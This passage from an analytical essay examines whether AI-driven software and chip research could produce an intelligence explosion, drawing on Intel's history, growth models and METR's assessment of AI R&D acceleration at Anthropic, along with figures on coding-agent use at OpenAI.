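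This protection depends partly on the order of events. A supplier has a strong bargaining position if the leading AI company can't keep improving its AI without the supplier's machines. That position would be weaker if a software explosion had already given the company AI that could design substitutes, although the company would still need time to build them.

### Intel already had a loop

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, has argued that Intel already had a loop of this kind. Tens of thousands of people there used huge numbers of processors to design better ones, which then helped to design the next generation, and this led to Moore's law rather than an intelligence explosion.

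Intel's history is the best historical evidence against the idea that feedback through better hardware could cause a fast intelligence explosion. Intel had far more people and money than any small team, and its loop of better chips and more factories ran for decades without causing one.

The main reply is that people remained the scarce input, because each new chip automated only part of the work. Suppose a design project takes 100 weeks, and the engineers spend 20 of them waiting for computers. Chips that are twice as fast save ten weeks, which speeds up the project by 11%. Infinitely fast chips would speed it up by 25%. Yudkowsky guessed that computers from the future would have cut Intel's doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen, which implies that waiting for computers took up only about a twentieth of the time.

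Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction. They agree that feedback loops are not new, since better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. The difference now may be that AI is taking over a growing share of the work, so each improvement speeds up more of the next round.

The historical returns to chip research strengthen this reply. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, and each doubling of research inputs produced five such doublings, research inputs doubled only about once every ten years. Those inputs grew because the industry hired more researchers and bought more equipment, not because better chips supplied them. In a fully automated loop, each doubling of computing power per dollar would also double the number of AI researchers that a fixed budget could run. Steady growth at Intel is therefore compatible with a runaway under full automation.

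Even so, Intel's history shows that a hardware loop can run for a long time without accelerating when people do most of the work. AI already helps with chip design, as Chan and colleagues note, but it is a long way from replacing everyone at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. If AI had replaced all of Intel's engineers, the company would still have had to wait for new factories.

### Naam's later argument

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (September 2026) turns from Intel to AI companies and estimates that the loop through which AI improves itself would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's chain reaction terms, that would mean each unit of progress triggers only 0.1 to 0.2 units of further progress. A 10% improvement from outside the loop would then grow to between 11% and 12.5% before the chain reaction died out.

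Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology. He admits he could be wrong, notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises the main arguments of Naam's essay. AI can automate only short stretches of AI research, and each gain in its ability should speed up research by less than the last. Faster progress therefore requires exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating, though others had disputed this by November.

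The argument about compute and money is a serious objection to a loop made only of software, because software can't supply more chips. It is a weaker objection to a loop in which AI earns the money for chips or helps make them. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if it does not depend on growth in outside inputs such as training compute. Chips that a company buys with its AI revenue are not an outside input in the same way. The objection then depends on whether revenue grows as fast as the cost of further progress. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of progress has become more expensive.

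On the other side, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects AI to improve very quickly at AI research, as it did at mathematics. He reasons that AI can practise thousands of times on problems whose answers are easy to check. That seems much less true of chip manufacturing, where checking an answer may require making the chip.

### Automating software and hardware research together

The loops can produce explosive growth together even if none is strong enough to do so alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, who can then improve both software and chips. Higher economic output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if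 these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A much simpler version shows how the loops combine. Suppose that only software and chip research matter, and that the number of people and the budget stay fixed. Let *r*<sub>S</sub> and *r*<sub>H</sub> be the returns to software and chip research, and let *f*<sub>S</sub> and *f*<sub>H</sub> be the shares of the work that AI does. If effective compute doubles, AI labour doubles too. That eventually produces *f*<sub>S</sub>·*r*<sub>S</sub> doublings of software efficiency and *f*<sub>H</sub>·*r*<sub>H</sub> doublings of compute per dollar. Growth can therefore run away if

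f<sub>S</sub>·r<sub>S</sub> + f<sub>H</sub>·r<sub>H</sub> > 1

The table shows how much chip research AI would have to do to reach this threshold once it does all software research. The last column shows the amount if thinking accounted for only half of past progress in chips.

| Returns to software research | Share of chip research needed, if *r*<sub>H</sub> is 5 | Share needed, if *r*<sub>H</sub> is 2.5 |
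|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 2% | 4% |

If software progress almost sustains itself, automating a little chip research can be enough to make overall progress self-sustaining. The full model gives a similar result. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research, with 5% automation elsewhere, led to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years.

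The small percentages need some caution because the simple version assumes that AI and people can replace each other fairly well. If they can't, an industry that automates only 5% of its chip research soon gains almost nothing from more AI, because the other 95% limits progress. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation keeps advancing fast enough. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast chip research is automated, which their simulation doesn't show.

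Chan and colleagues focus on software for the near term. They argue that a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek worked on both papers, and the two positions are compatible because chip research could be enough to make growth explosive eventually without having much effect in the first year or two.

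The six-year date is harder to reconcile with the delays. If each round of new factories takes two or three years, six years allows only two or three rounds. Ord's argument about generation times implies that a literal singularity in six years would require people or robots to build factories almost instantly. A more modest reading is that progress might become very fast within about six years, with software causing most of the early acceleration.

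### Could a small team run the loop?

The team of ten could probably take part in the first loop. Designing a chip is mostly computer work, and capable agents might do much of it. The team would then have to persuade TSMC or another manufacturer to make the chip, and find enough memory and other components. If the design were twice as good for the same money, the team could double its compute without raising its budget. But it would have to wait many months for the first delivery, then find another improvement and wait again. At one doubling a year, a tenfold gain would take more than three years, which is longer than the chip industry would need to increase its sales tenfold at its recent pace.

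Selling the design would be quicker. A modest improvement to a popular AI chip could be worth billions of dollars, and $2 billion would rent about 90,000 H100s for a year, ten times the team's original delivery. This seems the most realistic way for a small team to turn its AI's work into a sudden increase in compute. The team would still need other companies' factories and existing chips, and the buyer would probably also sell the better chips to the team's competitors. To keep the loop going, the team would need a series of equally valuable inventions.

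The second loop is out of reach for a small team. An advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs machines from specialist suppliers in several countries. Even Intel, which ran its own factories, bought the machines that printed its circuits from other companies. A team with extraordinary robots could eventually build its own versions, but by then it would have become an industry with mines, power stations and factories.

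## What happened at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are also human-machine teams, though far larger than the team of ten, and their compute has grown very fast. By late 2026, AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is a big change but well short of the tenfold pace that would count as an explosion. People disagree about how much of the speedup came from extra compute.

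### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

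The public evidence for this is mainly AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report, gives the results of different methods:

| Method | Pace since October 2025, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
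| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

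The baseline also affects the result. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as the twelve months before October 2025, but METR's baseline covers nineteen months. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow during that time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that was still running when METR's assessment came out, points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index also roughly doubled in speed, but in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers). Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024, so its doubling in late 2025 could be the result of the same change of method a year later.

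This is a good reason to doubt that AI researchers caused the original break in the trend. The faster pace has lasted, but so has OpenAI's, so that doesn't show whether AI researchers were the cause. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025.

### Training compute is an unlikely cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, and the training compute used in each domain, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could therefore compare the growth of training compute before and after the acceleration began, without inferring it from Anthropic's spending.

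A rough calculation supports this. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms multiply that by 3.5, effective compute grows about 16-fold a year. Doubling the pace of overall progress, with the same contribution from algorithms, would require training compute to grow about 70-fold a year. Even tenfold growth, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's spending on compute rose during 2026, would make overall progress only 29% faster. These estimates assume that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

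Some of the gain may still have come from larger models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This version also fits the data quite well. If Mythos's size caused the jump, it was a one-time gain from training compute, much like the gain the team of ten would get from training a larger model by its old method. But the scores of unreleased models make it hard to attribute all of the gain to one jump. Mowshowitz notes that including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

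However, Anthropic could also have sped up its research by running more experiments or more agents, even if its training runs grew no faster than before.

### The 80% and the missing evidence

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

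Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, its details on bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, the reasons for crediting AI. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

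METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens for its analysis. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The public facts make a large role for AI plausible. Growth in training compute had not sped up, and AI was doing much more of the research by the summer of 2026 than at the start of the year. The timing also fits METR's view that AI matters more now than it did in late 2025. But these facts don't establish 80% or any other specific figure.

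Under Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly automated research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, Anthropic said only that it might do so imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

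### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra uses METR's estimate to work out how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all of the acceleration. Let *s* be software's usual share of progress. To double the overall pace, software progress has to become

1 + 1/s

times as fast. With a share of one half, that is 3 times, and with a share of two thirds it is 2.5 times. Cotra also arrives at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's figures are uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

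Cotra then accounts for experiments by assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to increase 4 to 9 times, which is the square of the software speed-up.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times and says that the true number could be substantially higher or lower. A rough check gives a range of about 6 to 22 times, which includes Cotra's 10 but is very wide. At the upper end, a company whose software improves three times as fast for six months gets a year ahead of schedule. Leading companies used to need about 2.4 times as many staff to keep up their pace for another year, so the necessary labour rises from 9 times to about 22. At the lower end, software improves twice as fast, the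 company gets six months ahead, and the necessary labour rises from 4 times to about 6.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain here to putting researchers in a bubble where they live through ten days for each day outside. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain of the same kind as one where a company would be equally happy to keep its AI help or to give it all up and have its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. The post considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even that level at the time.

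Anthropic staff have given a figure of about 12 times, but this is weak support for Cotra's 10. It was the highest estimate in informal polls on the company's Slack, and METR gave these polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers.

Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was only about 2.5 times. Taking the square root, as Cotra does, would make software progress 1.6 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 times as fast, which is at the bottom of METR's range. Kwa's estimate covers only the help researchers get with coding, and Anthropic had better models by October. Even so, AI would have had to become several times more useful within a few months to close the gap.

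### Tadepalli's objection

The gap is smaller if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Cotra's tenfold figure assumes that experiment compute did not grow any faster, and ruling out training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that companies give faster researchers more compute, which suggests that experiment compute did grow faster.

Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Suppose AI makes researchers *K* times as productive. If each additional chip costs the same as the last, the company should increase its research compute *K*-fold too. This restores the original ratio of labour to compute, so another chip is worth as much as before. Software progress then becomes K<sup>0.55</sup> × K<sup>0.45</sup>, or *K*, times as fast.

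On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of this gain and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies that split to METR's 80%, and so attributes 44% of the total acceleration to AI and 36% to extra research compute. The other 20% comes from something else.

With the extra compute, a much smaller gain in labour is enough. If we don't allow for problems getting harder, researchers who are three times as productive and have three times the compute can make software progress three times as fast. Under the same formula, they would have to be about seven times as productive to achieve this without the extra compute. This makes Kwa's 2.5 and METR's doubling much easier to reconcile.

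### If each chip costs more than the last

The weakest assumption is that the cost of compute stays constant. Anthropic was already paying extra for short-term compute in 2026, and taking chips away from training or from customers also means losing the work those chips would have done.

When the cost of an additional chip rises, the company stops buying sooner. Let that cost be multiplied by *m* each time research compute doubles. If the company buys chips until the last one is only just worth its cost, and the value of a given gain in progress stays the same, research compute rises by a factor of K<sup>x</sup>, where

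x = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + log<sub>2</sub> m)

The table shows the result for researchers who become three times as productive.

| Cost of an additional chip, each time compute doubles | Increase in research compute | AI's share of the combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 times | 55% |
| 1.5 times as high | 1.7 times | 72% |
| 2 times as high | 1.5 times | 78% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.4 times | 81% |
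| 4 times as high | 1.3 times | 85% |

These numbers agree with Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, which puts AI's share at 80% only if the cost rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. But the shares in the table leave out the fifth of the acceleration that has other causes. With that fifth included, 81% of the combined gain is about 64% of the total acceleration.

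If labour and compute are complements, AI's share is smaller, and according to Barlark it stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling. Some staff METR interviewed described something like this. One said that coding no longer held them back, and that only ideas and compute did.

AI's share of the total acceleration also depends on the exponents. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, so if they divide their budgets well, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55. With an exponent of one third and a constant cost, AI's share would fall to 27%.

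Anthropic might also have been slow to move its compute. But AI could account for 80% of the combined gain only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this implausible because leading companies think about how to divide their compute all the time.

A full adjustment also seems doubtful. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. If Anthropic's research compute would have grown that fast anyway, an extra threefold increase would mean 11-fold growth in one year. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose at about that rate during 2026, but some of the increase went to higher prices and to chips that served customers. If Anthropic made half of the adjustment on a log scale, extra compute would account for about 23% of the total acceleration. That seems a better guess than 36%, though confirming it would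 require Anthropic's own figures for research compute.

METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli reads this as a sign that Anthropic can give its researchers more compute. The planned assessment included a check of how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

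### What the extra compute would have done alone

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the productivity gain nor the extra chips, and METR can reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli suggests this as a charitable reading of the 80%.

Whether compute alone is enough is a separate question. The table shows the result of applying Greenblatt's formula to a threefold gain, assuming that software normally provides half of all progress.

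| What changes | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers become 3 times as productive | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Research compute triples | 1.6 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast |
| Both | 3 times as fast | 2 times as fast |

Tripling a company's compute would make overall progress about 30% faster if its researchers had gained nothing from AI. Doubling the pace takes both the extra compute and the researchers' gains from AI. Someone who saw only the last row might wrongly credit the whole acceleration to compute alone or to AI alone.

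The formula also implies that limiting research compute would slow progress. If Anthropic had been unable to expand its research compute, progress would have been 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli therefore thinks the result supports rules that limit research compute.

### OpenAI's summer of agents

OpenAI had a more sudden increase in a narrower use of compute, its researchers' internal coding agents. According to figures it published in September 2026, the heaviest tenth of users went from using about $1,000 worth of agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 worth by the end of August (cited in Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

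A sevenfold rise in three months means a doubling about every month. Emberson finds the same pace for OpenAI's researchers in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valuing their use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Switching to a more expensive model therefore also counts as an increase, so the number of chips in use may have grown by more or less than sevenfold. The heaviest users are also not representative of everyone else.

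This is close to what happens when the team of ten suddenly gets enough chips to run many more agents. OpenAI's progress did not become seven times as fast, and there was little reason to expect it to. If AI can do only half of the research tasks, even ten times as many agents may increase a team's output by less than a fifth. Causation probably also ran the other way for much of the summer, with OpenAI's researchers using more agents because the agents had become more useful.

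Another figure from September is that OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) explains that this counts how long the agents run, whether or not their work succeeds. Three eight-hour days make 24 hours, so the figure is equivalent to about one agent per researcher running around the clock.

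In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported agent use alongside measures of output, including lines of code changed, experiments, and the company's own capability index. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. The output measures are more useful than agent use for judging whether research has sped up, but OpenAI's models and compute were both changing, so a rise in output would not show which was responsible.

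### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

As of August 2026, Claude led more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. This is Anthropic's best-known figure, and it measures what the company's models do, not how much compute they use. Anthropic has proposed the same measure for other leading companies.

The change helps show when extra compute is useful. As an illustration, if the two percentages are the shares of research tasks that AI could do, and σ is 0.61, as in Tadepalli's earlier model, unlimited compute for agents would have raised research output by less than 3% in February. By August, it could have raised output 2.2-fold. Anthropic could not have achieved the larger gain in February just by running more copies of the models it had.

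The same model makes Cotra's tenfold gain hard to explain. AI would have to be able to do about 59% of the tasks before even unlimited compute could raise output tenfold. There are several possible explanations. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the 26% understates what AI can do. The share may have grown between August and October, or people may be better at working around bottlenecks than a σ of 0.61 implies. The tenfold estimate could also be too high.

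Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 if its share keeps rising as it did in 2026. Extra compute for agents would then be worth far more than it is now. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life". People may hand over those parts last, and a straight extrapolation does not account for this.

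### A cleaner experiment

None of these company figures separates the effect of better models from that of more compute, because both changed at once. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) shows how an experiment can isolate the effect of better models. METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

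The pilot was small and had a single, well-specified task, and optimising a script is much easier to score than choosing a research direction. It also compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either speeds people up compared with working without AI. Fable 5's advantage could come from more training compute, better training methods, or both. Cunningham and colleagues suggest trials with randomly assigned compute, which would test the effect of extra chips more directly.
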